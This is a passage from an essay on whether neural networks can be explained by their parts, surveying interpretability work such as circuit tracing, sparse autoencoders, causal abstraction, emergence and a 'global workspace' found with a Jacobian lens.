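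Many of the failures have known causes. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but doesn't show the reason, which is that the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". Wang and colleagues' older approach handles such cases better because it deals with attention heads directly.

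Error terms can also hide the explanation. The researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

These failures are weak evidence for holism, since a method shouldn't be expected to find mechanisms in parts of the network it leaves out. But the graphs can be misleading even where they seem to work. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the local replacement model and in the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. A graph may therefore identify the features that matter but get the steps between them wrong. It may then fall short of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, even though the error terms make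 its output match the original model's exactly.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers at Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations. It is still unclear which parts work best. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave much better graphs than neurons did, but Arora and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that neurons can work equally well.

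### Training a network to have small circuits

Another approach is to train the original network so that its circuits are small. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, which leaves fewer connections to follow (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

For several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each network as they could while keeping it good at the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary (dense) networks that predict text about equally well. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

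They also did the reverse experiment, removing only the circuit. Performance fell severely, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. The result for the GPT-2 circuit was less clear, because other heads could take over from the name movers.

The drawback is that the networks people use are dense. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds by training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them. These are linear maps that translate the activations of one network into those of the other, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers can still make good predictions about a text. With good bridges, researchers could use a readable sparse circuit to form hypotheses about the dense network. But two networks can have matching activations and still compute them by different mechanisms, and transcoders have the same problem.

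Researchers can also learn little from a circuit for one task about what its parts do in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. Their descriptions of single weights, meant to hold across tasks, worked mainly for sparse models. For the dense networks in common use, researchers can therefore explain some behaviours by circuits without knowing whether the parts play the same roles in other behaviours.

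### When other parts take over

Holists can find their best evidence in experiments that remove a part. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they switched off all the name mover heads, which were mainly responsible for producing the name, but the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had started copying the name, and the researchers identified the eight most important as backup name movers.

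Researchers suspected that dropout caused networks to compensate for missing parts. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, so it favours networks that don't depend on any one part. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer partly compensated.

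The effect is a serious problem for ablation. Researchers remove a part to learn what it contributes to the intact network, but the experiment measures how a damaged network behaves. If other parts take over its function, the removed part seems unimportant, as the name movers would if the 5 percent fall were the only evidence. A holist can argue that a part's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, and that researchers are mistaken to assign the part a role of its own.

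This also fits the gradual decline in performance that early connectionists saw when they removed units from their networks. Millière and Buckner report that many attention heads in modern language models seem redundant too, since researchers can switch them off with little visible effect.

Ablation can mislead even without compensation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a classic computer chip. They chose a chip because engineers understand it at every level, so they could check whether the methods explained it correctly. Damaging parts of the chip to find out what they did was a poor guide to how it works.

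Suppose a chip runs three programs, and only one of them uses a certain instruction. Removing a transistor that the instruction needs would stop that program and leave the other two running. A researcher might conclude that the transistor is dedicated to that program, when it performs a small general operation that the other two happen not to need.

The chip shows that experimental methods can mislead, but it doesn't support holism. Engineers designed it from parts with stable roles and can explain it completely in terms of them. An experiment can give a misleading account even of such a system, so a similarly confusing result from a neural network doesn't show that the network lacks parts.

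### Is compensation a mechanism?

A reductionist can reply that compensation is itself a mechanism with parts. Suppose part A normally outputs 3 and part B makes up any shortfall:

B = max(0, 3 − A)

output = A + B

Suppose a network adds the outputs of two parts, A and B. Normally A outputs 3 and B outputs 0, so the total is 3. If we remove A, B outputs 3 instead and the total doesn't change. It doesn't change if we remove only B, either. Ablating each part separately would suggest that neither matters, but removing both brings the total to 0. We can still explain this network completely by its parts, because B has a stable role, which is to make up any shortfall in A's output.

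The backup heads in GPT-2 small resemble B in some ways. When the name movers were removed, a small group of other heads took over, and Wang and colleagues could find them with the same path patching as before. They could also examine what each backup head had done before the removal. Four had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and the other two had favoured "John" in different ways.

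Some compensation may come from a simple fixed rule, without any backup. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the leading token. Suppose these layers subtract half of that score. A leading token with a score of 4 then ends up with 2. If an ablation reduces the 4 to 2, the late layers subtract only 1, leaving 1. The ablation removed 2 points, but the final score fell by only 1, even though no other part took over the missing job. Experiments would have to determine whether this accounts for much of the Hydra effect.

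B has a role of its own, even though describing that role means mentioning A, because B needs only one number from A. Similarly, predicting the temperature in one of Simon's rooms requires only the average temperature of the room next door. A holist who objected to any mention of A would be setting the standard too high.

The reply is weaker for combinations of heads. Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, and their description of the heads didn't explain why. The circuit may have been missing ordinary parts, such as more backup heads or the MLP layers. Or different heads may compensate when different combinations are removed, with no rule that predicts which ones.

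Researchers could test this by writing a rule for each backup head, predicting what happens when they remove untried combinations of heads, and then removing them. The general evidence so far is mildly encouraging for reductionists. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one layer usually affects only a small number of later layers, which makes it less likely that every repair involves the whole network.

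## Is there one correct way to divide a network?

Rival descriptions of a network can all pass every test that researchers set. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, under given assumptions, the data determine its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes an agreed set of tests. They count two explanations as rivals only if both are of the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in which neurons carry it out.

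A small network for XOR shows how rivals arise:

neuron 1 = max(0, 1 + 2x − 2y)

neuron 2 = max(0, 1 − 2x + 2y)

output = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 2

| x | y | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Describing these neurons as logic gates requires choosing how large an activation counts as "on". With a cutoff of 2, neuron 1 is on only for "x without y", neuron 2 is on only for "y without x", and the output is on if either neuron is on. With a cutoff of ½, neuron 1 is off only for "y without x", neuron 2 is off only for "x without y", and the output is on if either neuron is off. Both readings fit all four inputs, but neuron 1 signals "x without y" in the first reading and neuron 2 signals it in the second.

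An experiment can decide between the two cuts. If we copy neuron 1's activation from the run with x = 1 and y = 0 into the run with x = 0 and y = 1, both neurons are at 3 and the output is 4. The high cut correctly predicts that the output will be on, while the low cut predicts that it will be off. The high cut also correctly predicts the result of every other swap of this kind.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

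Méloux and colleagues asked whether exactly one explanation always passes such tests. They trained networks on logic functions, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network for XOR had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They searched it using the two usual approaches. Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that implement it.

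Starting from circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each sub-network's activations fit about 536 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two candidates, although they could list 56 formulas for XOR. They looked for neurons that responded to swaps exactly as the algorithm's variables would. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

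Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the count, at least up to four functions. Large language models have far more neurons than these networks but also do far more with them, so it is hard to guess which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

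The circuit counts probably exaggerate the problem. The test required only the right output, so adding an unneeded connection to a working circuit can produce another circuit that passes. The test would also accept either of the identical parts P and Q alone, while Wang and colleagues' completeness test would accept only the pair.

Stricter tests should therefore rule out many rival explanations, and Méloux and colleagues suggest some, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out any component. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different account just because it uses one more neuron. Their result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss than the circuit counts, because both algorithms had passed an intervention test.

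### Matching a network to an algorithm

The swap test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's variables in a way that respects interventions. This means that changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

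*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore gives each variable its own non-overlapping group of neurons.

That is too strict for distributed representations, so researchers usually first transform the activations with an invertible function called an alignment map. They then swap some of the transformed numbers between two runs and apply the inverse. For the earlier pair of neurons, a + b and a − b, the map takes half their sum and half their difference. To replace a = 2 with a = 5 while keeping b = 1, we transform the activations (3, 1) into (2, 1), change this to (5, 1), and transform it back into (6, 4). Researchers score the match between algorithm and network by the share of swaps after which the network gives the output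 that the algorithm predicts.

Here the alignment map is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, for all swaps between real inputs, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
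- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the exact input.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. Each layer's activations identify the input, so the map can assign the values that the algorithm's variables should have for that input. After a swap, the inverse map can select activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The match is perfect, but the map is performing the algorithm's computation.

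The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly preserve their inputs, if we ignore rounding. They concede that some networks may not be able to produce every output, though language models seem able to in practice.

They then tested whether such maps can be learned, using sentences like the one about Mary and John and an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order of the names. Their language models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. Yet before training, when the weights were still random, non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size.

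These maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the sentences used to fit them, which suggests they had partly memorised the names. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, there was one of the three candidate algorithms that no map matched much better than chance, though further experiments suggested that a more powerful map could have matched it. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

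Restricting the maps to linear ones makes the test informative again. For the task with names, linear maps scored almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. For the equality task, linear maps matched the algorithm much worse in the last of the network's three layers, a difference that did not appear with non-linear maps.

The restriction is justified only if the network stores its variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view on the evidence of their own experiments but say they can't justify this formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that uses a non-linearly stored variable, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. (The circle for the days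 of the week doesn't count as one, because a linear map can isolate the plane that contains it.)

Linear maps can mislead too. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), some of them link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, such a link made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but more flexible maps made these false links more likely. Researchers therefore need to test a match on new names and new kinds of sentence, whatever type of map they use.

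### Two dictionaries from one model

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem even though their directions are linear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. If the dictionaries listed the model's true features, they should have contained nearly the same entries.

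Paulo and Belrose matched the entries of two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder directions and by decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. By this standard, dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their entries, while dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 percent.

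Shared entries were easier to interpret on average, but some unshared entries were interpretable too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other dictionary pointed in a nearly unrelated direction and responded to something else.

Each dictionary might be an incomplete sample from a single, much longer list of features. If each dictionary contained a random 42 percent of that list, the chance that an entry in one dictionary would be missing from the other eight would be 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent. But when Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of entries appeared in only one. The dictionaries therefore aren't random samples of this kind, though a single list is still possible if some features are much harder to find than others.

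The amount of disagreement also depends on the method. Agreement was higher between autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty than between those that keep only the k largest entries. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the older penalty and smaller dictionaries found over 90 percent agreement. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Some of the disagreement may come from feature splitting, if two dictionaries divide the same broad concept differently.

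Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. This matters for safety checks because if one dictionary has no entry for deception, another dictionary trained on the same model might have one.

### Clocks and pizzas

Those dictionaries are different descriptions of one network. It is a separate question whether different networks solve the same task in different ways, as the two XOR networks in the discussion of attribution did.

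In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found what looked like another example in networks that add modulo 59. One network appeared to use what they called the clock algorithm, adding the two numbers' angles on a circle, as Nanda and colleagues had described. Another network, whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally, appeared to average their positions on the circle instead.

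On a 12-hour clock face, 8 + 5 and 10 + 3 both give 1. The numbers 8 and 5 are at 240 and 150 degrees, so their midpoint is at 195 degrees. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is on the opposite side of the centre, at 15 degrees. Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1. Each answer has its own line, and these lines divide the circle into narrow slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm.

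The two algorithms give each possible answer c a different score:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.71 for 8 + 5 and 0.26 for 10 + 3, so the network should be less certain about the second sum. For numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, so the method fails.

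The network with fixed attention behaved this way. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of its main circles in turn, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its output scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent. The network answered 32.8 percent of sums correctly with only one circle and 91.4 percent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

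Varying the strength of attention produced a sharp change from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had arranged the numbers in circles.

Two later papers dispute how different the clock and pizza networks are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats both as versions of a more abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles finding an unknown number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer to a group of numbers, and several frequencies together single out one. On this account, the clock and pizza networks are like two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures.

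In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the clock doesn't arise in practice. They examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. For one frequency, two dimensions captured over 99 percent of the variation in its neurons' inputs, and the inputs plotted in those dimensions formed the same filled disc as in the pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two supposed types were almost indistinguishable by this kind of measurement.

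Zhong and colleagues did measure a difference between the networks, though. The score for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in one network and much less in the other. Both sides accept the circles and frequencies, so they disagree mainly about the step that combines the two numbers, and about how large a difference in that step makes a different algorithm. Nanda and colleagues also described their own network as a clock, and their formula for its output may be right even if their account of this step has to change.

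If tasks have several common solutions, each network could still have one correct decomposition, but researchers would have to check each new network before applying what they learned from an old one. One network may also contain several solutions, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it used both a direct and an indirect route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

### True joints or useful cuts

Researchers often write as if every network had one true set of features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Iwan Williams and colleagues question this assumption, which they call the One True Decomposition. They note that feature splitting seems to be a failure only if there is a correct number of features. Biologists study animals at the level of organs, cells and molecules, without expecting any one level to be the correct one. Something that counts as one step at a higher level, such as a neuron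 firing, has its own mechanism at a lower level.

Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models for different purposes. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition for controlling a model's outputs might not be the best for detecting deception.

Pluralism works well for descriptions at different levels. A dictionary with one entry for base64 and a dictionary with three could both be useful, like a map of a country and a map of one of its cities. Pluralism works less well for the rival accounts that Méloux and colleagues found, which had the same purpose and level of detail. If two accounts differ on what a neuron contributes, a pluralist still has to ask whether one of them is wrong.

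That depends on whether the accounts make different predictions. The two readings of the XOR network did, and one swap was enough to reject the low cut. Other competing accounts may predict the same result for every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics. The two versions describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

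Pluralism also allows some divisions to be better than others. For example, a map that matches an algorithm to an untrained language model but fails on new names is a poor guide to prediction, even if its original score was perfect.

### Too many parts or none?

Méloux and colleagues found that far too many divisions passed their tests. This doesn't establish holism, which requires that some behaviour has no good division into parts. The disagreement between dictionaries doesn't establish it either, because some entries found in only one dictionary still respond to one recognisable thing.

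A holist can reply that passing such tests means little if so many descriptions pass, including descriptions of networks that can't do the task. This is a good reason to trust some earlier successes less, especially those that rest only on matching outputs. But we can't use a test that doesn't distinguish good decompositions from bad ones to show that no good ones exist.

Non-uniqueness counts against the strong reductionist view that a network consists of one set of atoms that researchers could eventually list. It is compatible with a more modest reductionism, on which we can explain a network by its parts but there may be more than one good way to choose them. Similarly, we can describe a straight journey as three kilometres east and four north, or use axes that point north-east and north-west. The components differ, but the journey is five kilometres long either way.

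A network's output after a particular change to its activations doesn't depend on how researchers divide the network into parts. Every acceptable decomposition has to predict such outputs correctly, including for changes that nobody used to find it. When two decompositions predict different outputs, researchers can make the change and see which is right. Modest reductionism still requires at least one decomposition to keep passing these tests, and researchers have yet to run most of them on large models.

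## Does emergent behaviour need an explanation at the level of the whole?

Even modest reductionism would fail for a behaviour that no set of parts could explain. People who expect to find such behaviour usually cite emergence. For neural networks, they can defend only weak emergence, which supports holism only if the behaviour remains hard to predict from even the best available set of parts.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

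In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, language models of the time scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then much higher above a certain size. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

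Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric can create such a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. If a test gives credit only when all ten are right, the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Expected score on the test |
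|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A series of models could improve steadily in the left column yet seem to gain the ability suddenly in the right column. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the reported jumps in a large collection of tests came from metrics that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

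The jump may still matter to a user, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But the shape of the curve is little evidence for or against reductionism, because neither a smooth curve nor a sudden jump shows whether a model has parts with stable roles. The network that adds modulo 113 began to answer unseen sums correctly quite suddenly during training, yet researchers can explain it by its parts, and the circuit responsible had been forming gradually.

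### A simpler description of the whole

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) say that in the science of complex systems, a higher-level property is emergent when a few variables, and a theory of how they behave, can replace a detailed description of many parts. They therefore ask for more evidence than a surprising jump in scores. To show this kind of emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find such variables inside it.

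Suppose a network of 100 neurons, each either on or off, outputs 1 if more than half of them are on and 0 otherwise. The network has about 10³⁰ possible states, but the number of neurons that are on has only 101 possible values. That number predicts the output perfectly, so knowing which neurons are on adds nothing to the prediction. The average temperature of a room in Simon's building works the same way.

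The count is a property of the whole layer, but explaining it by the parts works just as well as explaining it at the level of the whole, because each neuron contributes one vote. The modular-addition network also seems to meet the stricter standard, since positions on a few circles summarise what hundreds of neurons do. The features that reductionists look for are largely variables of this kind.

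A holist needs a harder case, such as a short rule that predicts which requests a model refuses even though the neurons, heads and directions that carry the decision differ from one request to the next with no pattern. A list of the parts' contributions would then be as long as a record of the behaviour itself, and the rule would be the only short explanation. To establish this, researchers would have to show that the rule summarises the behaviour well, and also look for stable parts underneath it and fail to find them.

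### Explanations from shape

Rabiza, whose earlier work applied mechanistic explanation to AI, now defends an alternative. Topology studies properties that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a shape has a hole, and network scientists also use the word for patterns of connection. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that such properties can explain a network's behaviour without an account of its components. He takes four conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. The fact that a is F explains why b is G (a and b are often the same thing) if:

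- a is F, where F is a topological property.
- b is G, where G is an empirical property.
- If a had been F′ instead of F, b would have been G′ instead of G.
- The fact that a is F answers the question of why b is G.

The third condition rules out mere correlation. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but forcing the needle up would not prevent the storm.

Rabiza's simplest case comes from a 2014 article by Chris Olah. A network receives one number, x, and must assign it to one of two classes. Class A runs from −⅓ to ⅓. Class B lies on either side of it, from −1 to −⅔ and from ⅔ to 1. The network has one hidden unit, whose activation always rises as its input rises, and a final step that separates the classes with a single cutoff.

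No choice of weights will work. The hidden unit can stretch, squeeze or reverse the line, but class A always stays between the two pieces of class B, and a single cutoff can't separate it from both. Adding more layers of one unit each doesn't help, because each layer also either preserves or reverses the order of the points.

Two hidden units in the same layer are enough. The first switches on when x is above −½, the second switches on when x is above ½, and the output is the first minus the second.

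| x | Class | First unit | Second unit | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In Rabiza's analysis, having one hidden unit is the topological property and failing to classify the data is what it explains. The third condition holds because a second unit would make success possible. (He writes that the network would then succeed, which also requires training to find suitable weights.)

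This explanation is compatible with one in terms of parts. It covers every one-unit network of this type, including those nobody has built, which inspecting particular weights could not do. But it doesn't explain how a successful network works, whereas the table does, by giving each of two units a stable role. The proof of failure also relies on a fact about a part: the unit's activation only rises as its input increases.

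That fact does not hold for every activation function. SiLU, the function in the gated neurons of most current language models, dips slightly below zero before it rises. If a single SiLU unit receives 3x − 1.6, its activation is below −0.17 everywhere in class A and above −0.10 everywhere in class B, so a cutoff of −0.15 separates them. Rabiza does limit the argument to functions that always rise, but this excludes SiLU.

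He also generalises from the example that n-dimensional datasets require n + 1 hidden units. This holds for Olah's second case, a disc surrounded by a ring in two dimensions, which needs three units. But if class A is on the left of a plane and class B is on the right, one unit is enough. The rule can also give too few units. If the classes alternated over five intervals on a line instead of three, two smooth, always-rising units in one layer would not be enough. The number of units needed depends on how the classes are arranged, which the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine.

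### Shape in trained networks

Proofs are rarely possible for larger networks, so researchers rely on measurements. Rabiza reports that Stier and Granitzer (2019) generated 10,000 networks with different connection patterns and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. Networks with a greater mixture of short and long paths tended to be more accurate. Corneanu and colleagues (2020) built a graph of which neurons in an image model were active together. They used measurements of the holes in this graph to predict the model's test accuracy to within about 5 to 8 percent without a test set.

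These are properties of whole networks, and researchers can measure them without knowing what any neuron does. But the evidence for most such cases is correlational. Rabiza accepts this and calls many of them "candidate explanations". A predictor of test accuracy can be useful, as a barometer is, without explaining why the model succeeds.

Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019) came closer to an explanation, because they intervened. They found that the filters in the first layer of image networks tend to form a circle, in which each filter detects edges at a slightly different angle from its neighbour. They then trained networks on handwritten digits with the first layer fixed to an ideal circle. When tested on photographs of house numbers, these networks were considerably more accurate than networks with random filters or normally learned ones. The researchers didn't test what happens when a circle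 that a network has already learned is removed.

Here the pattern at the level of the whole is an arrangement of parts. Each point on the circle is an edge detector whose role a person can state in a few words. The circle also shows that the detectors together cover every angle, which someone studying one detector at a time could miss. A reductionist can include this coverage in an explanation by parts.

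Rabiza partly agrees, describing mechanistic, topological and mixed explanations as complementary, each suited to different questions. He also claims that topological explanations can reach further than mechanistic ones in some respects, and that large networks often resemble non-decomposable systems. Dense interaction makes decomposition difficult, but it doesn't show how many of the interactions matter at any one time. Tigges and colleagues' experiment suggests that many don't, since switching off most of a language model's neuron activations made its predictions only slightly worse.

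### Patterns across a population

Other researchers study populations of neurons rather than single ones. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version in *Representation Engineering*, which they describe as a top-down approach. They choose a concept, such as honesty, and give a model pairs of prompts that differ in it, such as a request for an honest answer and a request for a dishonest one. If three neurons have activations (4, 1, 2) for the first prompt and (2, 3, 2) for the second, the difference is (2, −2, 0). If many pairs give similar differences, their common direction may represent honesty. Researchers can detect the concept by measuring activations along this direction, and try to control it by adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it from them.

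Such a direction does not correspond to any single neuron, so the method is an alternative to explaining behaviour neuron by neuron. But a direction with a consistent meaning and effect is still a part in the sense used here. Representation engineering does not explain how the model computes the direction or what later layers do with it, so an explanation in terms of circuits could complement the method.

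In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) call for more holistic methods because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. They look for "chunks", patterns of activity that recur across a group of neurons. To find the chunk for a known concept, they average each neuron's activity across occurrences of the concept and keep the neurons that stay close to their averages. New activity counts as an instance of the chunk if it is close enough to these averages.

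In one test, Wu and colleagues used a small recurrent network that had learned sequences containing ABCD. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each step to the next, and its prediction depends only on that state and the current input. When they replaced the hidden state with the average one for A and gave the network the input B, it predicted C. Replacing the whole state was bound to have a large effect, so the more informative result is that an average state worked in place of the exact one. They also report that inducing chunks in larger language models made the models write about the associated concepts.

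This method still divides a network's activity into units, but the units are recurring states, called chunks, rather than neurons. Its developers say its success depends on the network not using many different chunks for one concept in different contexts. Smolensky raised the same worry with his coffee example.

### A workspace that many circuits read

Gurnee and colleagues draw on global workspace theory in their account of how a language model is organised. The theory proposes that the brain has many specialised processes working separately, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that these processes can access. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the thoughts a person can describe and control with automatic processing, such as adjusting posture. Gurnee and colleagues report a similar division in Claude Sonnet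 4.5, and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

They found it with the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' outputs. For each layer, the J-lens averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream on the stream's final state:

J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at this layer at position t)

The average covers 1,000 texts and every position t′ from t onwards. Combining J with the model's final scoring step gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. The J-space of a layer contains the activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25.

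The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activations, but it strongly influences some kinds of reasoning. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the direction for "spider" is active although the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Similar swaps succeeded in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

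The researchers also checked whether any direction representing the unspoken concept would have worked as well. They found such directions by a different method and split each into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28 percent. When the J-space component was held fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6 percent of trials.

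Other behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model answered Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it answered Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish after the same replacement.

### Is the workspace a whole or a set of parts?

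Much of the evidence for a "global" workspace is evidence of parts with stable roles, although the name suggests a property that only the whole network could have. If the network's representation of "France" has the same role wherever it occurs, swapping it for that of "China" should produce China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In that example, it did. Across sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap.

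Identifiable parts of the network also carry out the sharing. MLPs in the middle layers amplify the J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. About 1 percent of the attention heads in the layers concerned appear to specialise in copying these directions between positions. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model what it noticed. It reported the concept 54 percent of the time, but only 9 percent of the time with those heads switched off. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not cause a similar drop.

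Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the workspace in language models consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, whereas their theory of the brain predicts specialised workspace neurons. The workspace is therefore a distributed representation, but it can still be divided into parts.

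Some of this stability may come from how the J-lens selects directions. Suppose one direction raises a word's score by 2 in every context, while another raises it by 5 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 5 in the rest. The average effects are 2 and 0, so the J-lens finds the first direction and misses the second. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the method favours what they call coherent features, but they remain agnostic about whether these have anything to do with a global workspace. A tool that selects directions with consistent effects will return parts that look stable, even if the rest of the network is not stable. The experiments with France and China still provide some further evidence, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, not for whether a circuit that looks up capitals can use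 them.

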